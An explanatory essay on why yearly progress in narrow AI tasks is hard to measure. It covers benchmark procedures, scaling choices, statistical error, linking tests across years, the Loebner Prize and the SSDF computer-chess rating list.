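# Measuring yearly progress in narrow AI tasks: why it is difficult and what a lasting benchmark programme requires

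## What a yearly measure of AI progress consists of

A yearly measure of AI progress is a figure for how much better AI systems became at some task from one year to the next. Researchers have produced such figures for chess, speech recognition, translation, image labelling and many other tasks, usually by giving systems a standard test and subtracting the earlier score from the later one. Each score depends on which systems took the test, what the test contained and how the testers gave it, and a change in any of these can change the figure even if the systems have not changed.

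Most such measures concern narrow tasks, meaning specific, bounded jobs for an AI system. In image labelling, one of the simplest, the system receives a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "bicycle" or "spaniel". Forecasters like narrow tasks because people can agree on what counts as success. For a survey of AI researchers, Grace (2016) wanted tasks close to existing projects because these are easier to think about. A two-legged robot winning a five-kilometre race was a good candidate, better than a robot winning an interpretive dance-off, which would need a broader mixture of skills.

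### From a task to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. One might consist of 1,000 photographs, each with a label that people have checked. The metric is the number used to report the result, such as accuracy (the share of photographs labelled correctly) or the error rate (the share labelled incorrectly). A system that labels 800 of the photographs correctly has an accuracy of 80% and an error rate of 20%. ImageNet, a well-known collection, holds over 14 million images, according to Stanford HAI's *AI benchmarks hit saturation*.

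A frequently cited definition by Raji and colleagues, quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), treats a benchmark as data plus a metric that together represent some task or ability. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds the condition that a research community adopts the combination as its common framework for comparing methods. Under this definition, 1,000 photographs and an answer key used by only one laboratory are not a benchmark.

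The same photographs can support more than one benchmark. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) gives the example of two benchmarks that share a dataset. One measures the highest accuracy reached, while the other sets a minimum accuracy and measures how fast the hardware completes the work. A change in accuracy can also be described in more than one way. On 1,000 photographs, a rise from 80% to 85% is a gain of 5 percentage points, or a cut of a quarter in the errors, from 200 to 150.

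The items and metric do not determine the test procedure, which is everything about how the test is given apart from the items: the instruction (or prompt), the tools, the time and computing budget, the number of attempts and the details of scoring. It includes, for example, whether the system sees the list of permitted names, whether it gets the photograph at full size, and whether the scoring software accepts "puppy" when the key has "dog". *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects their results, discusses such choices, even which company's servers run the model.

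Many current systems also work inside a scaffold, software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A scaffold for photographs might crop and enlarge each picture, ask the model the same question several times and choose the most common answer. So two developers can report scores on the same 1,000 photographs after testing their systems under quite different conditions.

A single measurement, then, is one system's score on one benchmark, under one procedure, on one date. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchy*, a language for specifying benchmarks, define the benchmark separately from the AI system and call the joining of the two a run. An older scheme, by Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, had three levels: problems, metrics and measurements. The fullest account comes from Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement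 Problem*, who puts a measurement into an equation. Without its subscripts, it comes to

$$Y = h(\theta;\, b, v, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the score, and $\theta$ is the underlying ability of model $m$ at date $t$, which nobody observes directly. The function $h$ turns ability into a score. It depends on the benchmark $b$, its version $v$, and three parts of the procedure: the prompting or scaffold $p$, the computing budget $r$, and the judge or scoring method $j$. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is error. Costa does not try to estimate any of these terms, and uses the equation to show what a trend line assumes. If only the model and the date differ between two scores, subtracting one from the other gives the difference between the models, plus some error. If the computing budget also increased, the result combines the effects of the model and the budget, and the two scores are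 not enough to separate them.

### What forecasters do with a series

A series is most often used to forecast later results. If the best accuracy on the photographs rose from 70% to 75% to 80%, the simplest forecast adds another 5 points for next year, though this cannot continue indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts among the strengths of this method that it relies on observable data and that several independent trends can support or contradict one another. Costa points out that to predict a date from a trend, a forecaster must also state exactly which quantity is being forecast, the variable against which progress is measured (calendar time or the computing power used in training), and the threshold that counts as arrival. The forecast "AI will master image recognition by 2030" leaves all three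 unspecified. A version that specifies them is "The best system will label 95% of these 1,000 photographs correctly, at one attempt each, by the end of 2030."

Forecasters also watch for changes of speed. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes growth in its own index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, as very useful for detecting whether AI capabilities have begun to grow faster. Detecting a speed-up requires better data than extrapolation does, because it means comparing one year's gain with another's. This takes at least three yearly scores, and a small inconsistency in any of them can create the appearance of a speed-up. For example, scores of 75%, 80% and 88% suggest that the yearly gain rose from 5 points to 8, but if the organisers relaxed the scoring rule before the last test and this added 3 points, there was no acceleration.

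A yearly series of scores also lets people check old forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of that year. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, their median forecast was 88% and the best recorded score was 80.9%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expresses such comparisons as a rate of progress relative to the group's detailed scenario, *AI 2027*. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Both kinds of comparison need a test that stays in use from the time of the forecast until the date it covers.

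### Best, typical and affordable

"How good is AI at labelling photographs this year?" can mean how good the best system is, how good a typical system is, or how much accuracy a fixed budget buys. These three measures can change at very different rates.

| What the figure describes | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 80% | 85% | +5 points |
| Median of the 20 systems tested | 62% | 72% | +10 points |
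| Best system costing at most $1 per 1,000 photographs | 58% | 76% | +18 points |

The state of the art is the best score that any system has reached by a given date. It is the figure quoted in headlines, and it is the right measure of what AI can do at all. But it describes a single system, which may be very expensive and used by few people. It also depends on which systems are eligible. Epoch AI compares the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the two groups may advance at different rates.

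"Typical" is harder to define. The median of the systems tested depends on which systems are included, and many new small, cheap models would lower it even if no existing system got worse. A median weighted by how many people use each system would be closer to ordinary experience, but it requires usage data as well as test scores.

Progress within a budget can be measured by fixing the price and tracking the score, or by fixing the score and tracking the price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) do both in *The Price of Progress*. To see how much improvement goes along with higher spending, they compare the rate at which scores rise over time with and without holding the cost of running the benchmark constant. They also warn that falling prices partly reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, not only technical progress. A budget can also be a limit on hardware. Epoch AI,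 for example, has asked what can run on a single top-end gaming graphics card.

The usual progress chart plots systems by release date and draws a line through the best ones. If the early systems cost a fraction of a cent per photograph to run and the later ones cost a dollar, a reader who uses the slope to predict what next year's budget will buy will expect too much.

### What has to hold from one year to the next

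Whichever question it addresses, a series needs a shared test procedure, participation by many developers, and continuity over the years before readers can rely much on its yearly figure. In Costa's equation, a shared procedure controls $p$, $r$ and $j$, and continuity controls $b$ and $v$. Participation determines which models $m$ appear in the record.

Suppose developer A makes the best image labeller in both years. On the same 1,000 photographs, with one attempt per photograph, its system would score 80% in year one and 85% in year two. Developer B's system would score 4 points lower each year, at 76% and 81%. The true gain in the state of the art is 5 points.

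Suppose A changes the procedure in year two by running its system inside the scaffold that crops, enlarges and votes, and reports 89%, a gain of 9 points. If the same scaffold would have raised last year's system to 84%, the model has improved by 5 points, and the other 4 come from the change in how A gave the test. The scaffold may also count as progress if nobody could have built it a year earlier. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* records a change of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic averaged its score for Claude Opus 4.5 over 5 trials, but for Opus 4.6 enabled reasoning and averaged over 25.

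Testers can use a shared procedure without giving every system the same prompt. A prompt that suits one model may work badly for another, whose low score then partly reflects the prompt. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, advises that testers should always score answers in the same way. How far they should standardise the conditions under which a system produces its answers, it says, depends on what they want to learn. This seems right for a yearly series, provided that testers allow the same amount of freedom for tuning every year. Agreement on such matters is recent. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent evaluation practices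 "are only beginning to emerge".

Even when every score is accurate, changes in who takes part can make progress look faster or slower than it was. If A stays away in year one and enters in year two, the best recorded score rises from B's 76% to A's 85%, a jump of 9 points. If A enters in year one and then drops out, the best recorded score goes from A's 80% to B's 81%, and progress appears to have stalled. The 2025 forecasting survey had a similar problem with RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. The final score came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if tested.

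Continuity fails when the organisers replace the photographs. Suppose the new 1,000 are harder, and A's improved system scores 78% on them, which looks like a decline from last year's 80%. The organisers can fix this by running last year's system on the new photographs too. If it scores 72%, A has gained 6 points on the new test, which at least shows that its system improved. A system or item that the organisers carry over for this purpose is called an anchor. Eckersley and Nasser suggested the same approach for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest with fresh questions every year, where the most successful earlier entrants would also answer each year's questions. Anchors don't help forecasters when a test did not exist at the time of the forecast. The AI Futures Project had registered no predictions for several benchmarks that it now considers important, because they appeared after it wrote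 its scenario.

The original photographs cannot be kept for ever, although that would be simpler, because they leak into training data. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. A system trained on the photographs and their labels can score well by recall. The main defence is a held-out test set, whose answers the organisers keep from developers. NIST announced a programme of this kind in July 2026, starting with image analysis. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), outside contributors supply datasets that are not publicly accessible, developers submit their models, and the programme applies the same metrics and scoring to every model.

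A test can also wear out through saturation, when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer tell them apart. Keeping the test secret does not prevent this. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that responds only within a certain range. If 20 of the 1,000 photographs are mislabelled in the answer key, a system that never makes a mistake scores 98%, and the difference between two systems scoring 97% and 98% may be mostly luck. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives quick saturation as the reason individual benchmarks are poorly suited to studying long trends. When a test saturates, the organisers need harder photographs, and they need to have kept last year's system working so that they can run it again.

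## What measurement theory says about comparing scores across years

Suppose one image labeller improves from 50% to 60% accuracy in a year, and another from 90% to 95%. Which improved more depends on whether improvement is measured in percentage points gained or in the share of errors removed.

| How the gain is counted | 50% to 60% | 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 5 |
| Share of errors removed | 20% | 50% |
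| Change in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The first system gained twice as many points as the second. But it cut its errors by a fifth, from 500 to 400 per 1,000 photographs, while the second cut its errors by half, from 100 to 50. The last row uses the odds of a correct answer, $s/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the accuracy. The first system's odds rose from 1 to 1.5, which raised their natural logarithm by 0.41. The second's rose from 9 to 19, which raised it by 0.75.

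### Why a score has no natural unit

Each way of counting suits a different purpose. A company that pays someone to correct every wrong label should count points, because the first improvement saves it 100 corrections per 1,000 photographs and the second saves 50. Someone who needs long runs without a mistake should look at the proportional drop in errors, because the first system went from one error every 2 photographs to one every 2.5, while the second went from one every 10 to one every 20.

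Log-odds come from educational testing. In the Rasch model, which Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applies to language models, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the system's ability $\theta$ and the item's difficulty $\beta$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

The log-odds of success then equal $\theta - \beta$, so a given gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on every item. Elo ratings for games use nearly the same formula, with an opponent in place of the item. Drawing on this tradition, Federiakin (2025) argues in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that an average score is only ordinal, meaning that it ranks systems without measuring the distances between them. Rasch-type models, known as item response theory, do give distances, but only by assuming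 the shape of the curve that connects ability to success. Another S-shaped curve may fit the same answers about as well but space the systems differently.

The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion about the speed of progress. If yearly scores are 70%, 80% and 88%, the gains shrink from 10 to 8 when measured in percentage points but grow from 0.54 to 0.61 when measured in log-odds.

The designers of a benchmark choose how many items of each difficulty to include, and this choice alone can change the shape of the progress curve. For example, of three systems released a year apart, the first might be able to label only easy photographs, the second easy and medium ones, and the third all of them. On a test with 500 easy, 300 medium and 200 hard photographs, they score 50%, 80% and 100%, so progress seems to slow down. With 200 easy, 300 medium and 500 hard, they score 20%, 50% and 100%, so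 it seems to speed up.

The mix of problems affects real leaderboards too. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from several software projects, some of which supply many more than others. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) gave each project equal weight and recomputed the score gap between every pair of the top ten entries. Of the 45 gaps, 38 changed by at least 1 point and 7 by at least 5.

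Even a scale that perfectly measured how well someone answers test questions would not be a scale for the skill behind the answers. If one pupil gets 6 sums right and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better.

The usual reply is that forecasters can still learn much of what they want to know. In the three-system example, both tests rank the systems in the same order, and on both the third system is the first to label the hard photographs. Rankings and milestones don't require a unit, although close rankings can still change with the mix of items. Because claims about acceleration do depend on the unit, it seems reasonable to believe them only if they hold in both points and log-odds.

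### How large chance error is

A score on 1,000 photographs estimates how the system would do on all photographs of that kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this precise by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error from this draw.

Its formula takes only a few steps. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let $s$ be the share of the whole population that the system gets right. An answer lies $1-s$ above the average with probability $s$, and $s$ below it with probability $1-s$. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

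$$s(1-s)^2 + (1-s)s^2 = s(1-s)$$

The variances of $n$ independent answers add up to $n\,s(1-s)$. Dividing the total by $n$, to turn it into a score, divides the variance by $n^2$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.95 percentage points for a system scoring 90% on 1,000 photographs and 0.90 points for a rival scoring 91%. If the two systems were tested on separate samples of photographs, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 1.31 points. By the usual 95% test, a gap counts as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 2.6 points. The observed gap of 1 point is well below that. Two equally good systems would show a gap of at least 1 point in more than 40% of such comparisons.

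More questions shrink the error, but slowly, because it falls with the square root of their number. The gap reaches 1.96 standard errors when

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times (0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.91 \times 0.09)}{0.01^2} \approx 6{,}600$$

This requires 6,600 questions per system. But if the true gap is 1 point, the measured gap will fall below 1 point about half the time and fail the significance test. To detect the gap four times in five, testers must replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the requirement to about 13,500 questions per system.

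Changes in the rate of progress are even harder to detect, because the calculation uses three scores and counts the middle one twice. In the earlier example of 75%, 80% and 88%, the yearly gain rose by 3 points. If each score comes from a fresh sample of 1,000 photographs, the standard error of that rise is about 3.1 points.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a system that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong. Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would.

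*evalci* (2026) observes that researchers have largely reported scores without error bars. The error bars they do report may be too short. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing systems item by item

Testers can measure the gap between two systems more precisely, without writing new questions, by giving both systems the same ones. Suppose the systems scoring 90% and 91% see the same 1,000 photographs. Both label 860 correctly and both get 50 wrong. The better system alone is right on 50, and the other alone is right on 40. The 910 photographs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap, so all its chance error comes from the other 90. Its standard error falls from 1.31 points to 0.95.

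The benefit of pairing depends on how often the systems agree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is about $s(1-s)$, the variance of one system's answers. Without pairing it would be about twice that. So pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed, from 6,600 to about 3,500 for the 95% test, and from 13,500 to about 7,100 to detect the difference four times in five.

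A language model can also give different answers to the same question on different attempts, and averaging over several attempts removes part of that noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, Wang estimates that two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the 95% test with one attempt per question and no pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging cannot remove the error that comes from the benchmark's particular choice of questions. Miller warns against turning down the randomness in a model's answers instead, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the remaining error larger.

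Pairing doesn't make very small score gaps statistically significant. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied a paired test to the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified, comparing each entry with the one just below it. None of the 29 gaps was significant. The typical gap was one problem out of 500, while neighbouring entries typically had different results on about 61. On a larger version of the benchmark, with 2,294 problems and entries that were further apart, 14 of 23 gaps between neighbouring entries were significant.

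An organiser who writes new questions each year and tests only the new systems gives up pairing entirely, because old and new systems never answer the same questions. Wang gives the example of one student who scores 50% on this year's exam and another who scored 60% on last year's. The second student's score may be higher simply because last year's exam was easier.

### Floors, ceilings and the middle range

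Guessing puts a floor under many scores. If a system must choose among four names for each photograph, blind guessing earns 25%. A system that knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest scores

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing 20%. If the organisers then offer ten names instead of four, the same system scores 28%. A reader who knew only the two scores would think that it had become much worse.

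Wrong answer keys limit the highest score a system can earn, and they also distort gains just below that limit. Suppose again that 20 of the 1,000 photographs carry a wrong label, and that a system rises from 95% to 97%. Its recorded errors fall from 50 to 30, or by 40%. But if it labels those 20 photographs correctly in both years and is marked wrong, its real errors fall from 30 to 10, or by two thirds.

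Item response theory can help find such items. The chance of a right answer should rise with ability, so a photograph that weak systems get "right" more often than strong ones is suspect. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Land and Bikel that uses item response models to find likely labelling errors and ambiguous items. Wang is more sceptical about judging individual questions, because a question can look faulty by chance when models' answers vary a lot between attempts. A flag is best treated as a reason for a person to check the label.

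A test measures systems best when their scores fall near the middle of its range. Ai2's *Fluid Benchmarking* defines an item's difficulty as the ability level at which a system has a 50% chance of getting it right, and its discrimination as how sharply it separates systems of differing ability. In the Rasch model, the information an item gives about a system is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the system's chance of success. An item the system gets right half the time gives 0.25, while one it gets right 99% of the time gives about 0.01, so it takes about 25 of the easier items to provide as much information as one of the harder ones.

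Real improvement is harder to detect near a test's ceiling because its effect on the score shrinks faster than chance error does. On 1,000 photographs, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points at a score of 50% and 0.44 at 98%. If all the items are equally difficult, a gain of 0.41 in log-odds raises a system's score from 50% to 60%, which is more than six standard errors. The same gain raises a score of 98% to about 98.7%, which is about one and a half standard errors.

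Which problems are of middling difficulty depends on which systems take the test. Liu and colleagues found that, of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, all of the top ten entries solved 285 and none solved 51, leaving 164 that can distinguish among them. Across all 134 entries, 94% of the problems still distinguished at least one system from another. In the item-response model they fitted, the test gave 2.3 times as much information about a middling system as about one in the top ten.

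Designers can choose items for the middle range in advance, but only for systems they already have. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps only the items that are informative for a panel of reference models. If a new model is much stronger than the whole panel, too few of those items are near its level, and the method has to generate harder ones. The same problem arises in a yearly test every time the best systems improve, so designers have to add harder items, which changes the test.

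### Linking one test to the next

Schools and examination boards have long needed to compare marks from different exams. They do this through linking, which relies on anchors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes the two usual kinds: common items, which appear in both exams, and common examinees, who take both.

With common items, the organisers might keep 200 of last year's photographs and add 800 new ones. Suppose the average score on those 200 rose from 70% last year to 76% this year, while the average on the rest of the test rose from 70% to 71%. Entrants improved by 6 points on identical photographs but by only 1 point on the rest, so the new photographs must be about 5 points harder than those they replaced.

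This method is vulnerable to contamination, which raises scores only on the kept photographs and so makes the new ones look harder than they are. The anchors also have to resemble the rest of the test. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) used 100 fixed anchor questions per dataset to connect a growing collection of language-model benchmarks, and predicted scores on the full datasets to within 2 to 3 points on average. Anchors spread over the whole range of difficulty and discrimination worked much better than the most discriminating ones alone.

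Common examinees, meaning those who take both tests, are much easier to arrange for AI than for people. A stored copy of last year's system can take both tests in full without learning from either, whereas pupils get tired, learn from the first test and leave school.

Suppose last year's best system scored 70 on the old test and scores 60 on its replacement, while this year's best system scores 75 on the replacement. Comparing both systems on the new test gives a gain of 15 points, but subtracting last year's score on the old test from this year's score on the new one gives a gain of only 5.

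| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's system | 70 | 60 |
| This year's system | not tested | 75 |

The same system scored 10 points lower on the new test, so the new test is 10 points harder for that system. Both systems answered the same questions on the new test, and the gain there is 75 − 60 = 15 points, three times the naive figure.

Filling the empty cell requires a further assumption. If the new test is 10 points harder for every system, this year's system would have scored 85 on the old one. But the same rule would turn a 95 on the new test into 105. Assuming a constant difference in log-odds instead avoids this problem. Last year's system had odds of 70 to 30 on the old test and 60 to 40 on the new one, so its odds were 1.56 times as high on the old test. This year's system has odds of 3 to 1 on the new test, and multiplying by 1.56 gives 4.67 to 1, or a score of about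 82. Comparing the two systems on the new test needs no conversion, and remains valid even if the old test had leaked into last year's training data and inflated the 70.

Costa shows with real benchmarks how much the choice of scale can matter. Six systems had scores on both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Costa fitted a straight line from the old scores to the new. A slope of 1 would mean that changing the test shifted every system's score by the same amount. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in raw points and 1.98 in logarithms of the scores. A yearly gain carried over in raw points would therefore grow by almost a third just because the test had changed.

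One anchor system is also a weak basis for a link, since it may happen to be unusually good at the old items or the new ones. With the six or seven common systems available, Costa could reliably detect that a slope differed from 1 only if the difference was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 common systems, if they were as spread out and as noisy as the existing ones. More elaborate statistical models need more. Habba and colleagues needed around 100 reference models for reliable predictions on one of their two collections, although 25 were enough on the other. Educational testing usually has many test takers and comparatively few items, while AI benchmarks have few systems and many items. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning that 30 test takers are too few to estimate the properties of individual items well.

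Errors also build up along a chain of links. If each yearly link has an independent standard error of 2 points, the comparison between year one and year eleven has a standard error of about 6. Rerunning a few of the oldest systems every few years, alongside last year's, would shorten the chain, as long as the test is not yet so hard that the oldest systems score near its floor.

### The Loebner Prize, a series without anchors

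The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for the most human-like chatbot. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) calls it the world's longest-running competition based on the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation. According to Eckersley and Nasser, from 2014 the organisers also asked the entrants a standard list of questions and marked each answer as plausible, semi-plausible or implausible. This should have provided the basis for a yearly series, since it applied one procedure to many developers' chatbots and gave each a numerical score.

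But the questions changed every year. VentureBeat's *Mitsuku chatbot wins most humanlike A.I. Loebner Prize again* reported that the chatbot Mitsuku scored 90% in the 2016 qualifying round and the runner-up 78%. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) records the questions put to 11 entrants in 2018, which included "Have we met before?" and a request for consent to record the conversation. One chatbot earned 2 for returning a greeting, then 0 for answering the consent request with "really, tell me more". If the best score in 2018 had been 80%, nobody could have said whether chatbots had become worse since 2016 or the organisers had asked harder questions.

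Mitsuku won every year from 2016 to 2019, and these results are sound because the entrants in any one year faced the same contest. But the wins show only that Mitsuku stayed ahead of its rivals, and Mitsuku and its rivals might all have improved a great deal or hardly at all.

Eckersley and Nasser called the metric "not stable", though still somewhat indicative of progress. They proposed re-testing the most successful earlier entrants, which in 2018 would have meant running the 2016 version of Mitsuku on the 2018 questions. Its developer entered the current version, which could serve the same purpose only if it had not changed since 2016. If the old version had scored 70% and the new one 80%, the 10-point difference would have shown progress on the same questions, though with a large chance error. For example, a score of 80% on 20 questions marked simply right or wrong has a standard error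 of 9 points.

Published transcripts make it possible to partly link scores from different years afterwards. New judges could mark the 2016 and 2018 answers together, which would show whether the marking had become stricter. This would not show whether the questions had become harder, because that requires putting the new questions to the old programs.

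## Games: long records from ratings and match play

Unlike the Loebner Prize, computer chess has rules that stay the same from year to year, results that need no judge, and old programs that still run and can play new ones. Games therefore supply some of the longest records of AI progress, and the chess record covers about forty years.

Match play also has no fixed top score. A set of chess puzzles eventually saturates, whereas opponents get harder to beat as their developers improve them. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines testers in 1970 who ask grandmasters to grade each move a program makes. This would have worked for decades, then failed in the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the winning ones. A decade later the best programs were all stronger than the graders, but playing them against each other could still show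 which was better.

### How an Elo rating works

Elo ratings turn results into numbers whose differences predict later results. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is $x$ points above the other's, the expected share of the points is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-x/400}}$$

For a rating lead of 100 points, $10^{-0.25}$ is 0.562, so $p = 1/1.562 = 0.64$. Over 100 games the stronger player should score 64 points, perhaps from 50 wins, 28 draws and 22 losses. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

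As Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a human player's rating rises when the player scores more than the rating formula predicts, and a factor called $K$ sets how fast it moves. FIDE, the world chess federation, makes $K$ four times as large for beginners as for players who have ever reached 2400. A fixed version of a program doesn't improve with practice, so a rating list can calculate its rating from its whole record at once. Late in 2023, for example, the program Lc0 0.29.0 had scored 63% against opponents with an average rating of 3493. The formula gives it a rating $400 \log_{10}(0.63/0.37) = 92$ points above that average, or 3585, which is one point below its published rating of 3586.

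This calculation uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so putting the ratings on the same scale as human ratings requires games against people.

### Forty years of the Swedish list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, started its rating list in 1984. Its members ran the tests at home on their own machines, and by the end of 1994, 132 of them had played more than 40,000 games. SSDF accepted no results from people with a commercial interest in computer chess.

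Every game on the main list allowed 40 moves in two hours. Two programs normally played a match of 20 games, each on its own computer, because a program that shares a machine cannot calculate during its opponent's turn. SSDF took each program's settings from the manual or the programmer, but programmers had no say over the time limit or the opponents.

A programmer could tune a program's opening library to beat its main competitors, so SSDF also looked for opponents among old programs that the programmer probably didn't own. It regarded matches between programs more than 400 rating points apart as meaningless. When it dropped an old computer from the printed list, it kept the computer's games in the calculation because they made the other ratings more stable.

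Hardware was harder to control. During 1993 and 1994, about half the testers with PCs had slower processors and half had faster ones. SSDF put the programs it expected to be strongest on the faster machines, which it thought added 35 to 40 points. Part of the gap between those programs and the rest therefore came from the hardware. SSDF also couldn't test one strong chess computer, the TASC R30, under its own name because nobody would lend SSDF one.

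Each entry on the list is therefore a program on a particular machine. To connect old machines to new ones, SSDF has run some programs on both. In the list reported by Sandin (2023), in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, the program Arasan 23.4 has a rating 79 points higher on the newer processor than on the older one, while Chiron 5.01 gains only 30. That list rests on 164,540 games by 440 computers. The leaders at several dates were:

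| Date | Program | Machine | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 4 MHz chess computer | 1631 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 450 MHz PC | 2607 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 2.4 GHz PC | 3238 |
| December 2019 | Stockfish 10 | 3.6 GHz PC | 3529 |
| December 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | PC with a graphics card | 3586 |

The top rating rose by 1,955 points in 39 years, or about 50 a year. Nobody could check that total by direct play, because the 1984 machine would be expected to score about one point in 77,000 games against the 2023 leader. The figure depends on games against a long chain of opponents in between.

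It also depends on how SSDF set the level of the list. SSDF played several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments and matched its ratings to the Swedish human scale. American ratings were about 150 points higher for the same strength. When computers' ratings seemed too high compared with people's, SSDF lowered the whole list. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists cuts totalling about 180 points between 1985 and 1989, and another of 100 points in 2000.

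These cuts do not change the gaps between programs, but they distort comparisons between old lists and new ones. In 1995 SSDF rated Genius 3.0 at 2440 on a 90 MHz Pentium. After the cut in 2000, the same strength would have been rated 2340, so a forecaster who missed the change would underestimate later progress by 100 points. If the 1984 figure in the table does not reflect any of the cuts, the true rise was about 280 points larger, which brings the average to 57 points a year.

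Other volunteers have built lists that rely on faster games. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* gives 2005 as the founding year of both CCRL and CEGT, two of the best known. Both keep separate lists for different time limits (for example, Banks, 2023, *CCRL 40/15, 2m1s and FRC 40/2 lists updated (09-09-2023)*). One list from CEGT (2023), with 5 minutes per player plus 3 seconds a move, contained 503,250 games by 382 program versions. Several new versions entered it with 2,000 games each and a margin of error of 13 or 14 points, while Stockfish 16 entered the Swedish list with 200 games and a margin of about 50. The faster lists are more precise, but they measure fast play, and a forecaster interested in slower play can't assume that the rating gaps between programs are the same.

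### Separating software from hardware

The 1984 leader ran on a 4 MHz processor and the 2019 leader on an eight-core 3.6 GHz one, so the gain of 50 points a year comes from both better programs and faster machines. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, tried to isolate the gain from software by subtracting an estimate of the hardware's contribution from the total gain.

The estimate of hardware's contribution depends on how quickly hardware speed is assumed to have doubled. SSDF found that doubling a processor's clock speed added about 70 rating points, both in the mid-1980s and in 1995. Hardware would therefore account for 35 of the 50 points gained each year if its speed doubled every two years, or about 23 if it doubled every three.

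Grace found that chess programs had improved by around 50 points a year over four decades, and that hardware could plausibly explain about half of this, though the estimates were "very noisy". Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is an extra piece that the weaker player places before the game starts as a handicap. Each doubling of hardware speed helped Go programs less than the one before, but the overall improvement was again consistent with hardware explaining around half of it.

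The Swedish list offers a rough check on Grace's estimate, because SSDF sometimes used the same machine for years. In ChessBase's *Fritz tops the computer lists again* (2002), SSDF's chairman reported that several programs had gained 50 to 100 points on the same hardware in almost three years. This is about 17 to 35 points a year from software alone, which fits the estimate.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a more direct test with two versions of Stockfish, one from 2013 and one from 2021. A good desktop processor from 2021 ran the program about 8 times as fast as one from 2013. With 8 times the computing power, the old version made up 189 rating points of the gap between it and the new version, but it needed 32 times the power to match the new version.

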